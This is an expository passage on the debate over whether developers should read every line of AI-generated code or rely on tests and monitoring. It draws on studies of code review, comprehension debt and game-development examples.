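Practitioners disagree about whether a person should still read all generated code. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. They analysed a sample of 3,100 with help from language models and used it to build a theory of how agents affect review. The documents contain arguments rather than measurements, and some come from companies that sell review tools, but they set out both positions in detail.

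Supporters of reading every line argue that tests check only the situations someone thought of. The shrinking power-up described earlier passed its unit tests but failed in play. Even the better tests in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment missed most of the faults. The experiment deliberately used faults that were hard to find, but hard-to-find faults are also the most likely to reach players.

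A developer who reads the code and understands how the door, the keys and the save system work together can also change them later. If nobody understands this, the next fault takes longer to find, and the team has to rely on the model's explanation of the code, which may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues call this lack of understanding comprehension debt. They warn that it can compound, because people who stop reading code closely get worse at reviewing it. Close reading also gives the team someone who can answer for the code, which matters when no person chose its design.

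People who prefer tests and monitoring argue that agents write more code than developers can carefully read. If a developer can carefully read 300 lines an hour, an agent that writes 3,000 lines a day creates ten hours of reading. Requiring someone to read everything does not give reviewers that time, so they skim, and their approval wrongly implies that they checked the code properly. Half of the agent users surveyed admit to approving code they do not fully understand.

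They also point out that even careful readers miss faults. Generated code tends to look clean, which can make reviewers less careful, and they are more likely to approve faulty code when it is complicated. Running the program can expose faults that are very hard to spot by reading. This argument is especially strong for games, because many faults lie in the scene rather than in the script. One practitioner who worries about the trend toward running code instead of reading it writes, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish". With a game, however, someone has to play the result in any case.

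Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides consider the same code. Developers gain little from a long-term understanding of a prototype that the studio will throw away next week, and they can test it quickly by playing it. Reading every line is worth the time for code that handles purchases or saved games, because that code is usually a small part of the program, its faults can stay hidden for weeks, and rollback may not repair the damage.

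Ordinary gameplay code that a team will extend for years is the hard case. Tests and monitoring may catch most of its immediate faults, but the problems caused by not understanding the code appear only when someone has to change it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these problems grow even when reviewers pay close attention, if they look only at the overall design. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of developers the same generated changes, having one group read them and the other rely on tests and monitoring, and comparing the faults each group misses and the time later changes take.

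Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, have surveyed 163 professionals in Finland and plan to interview between 20 and 50 people about how they decide to check AI-generated code when they are under pressure to work quickly. The interviews could explain why developers read some code closely and skip the rest, but they could not show how many faults developers miss by doing so.
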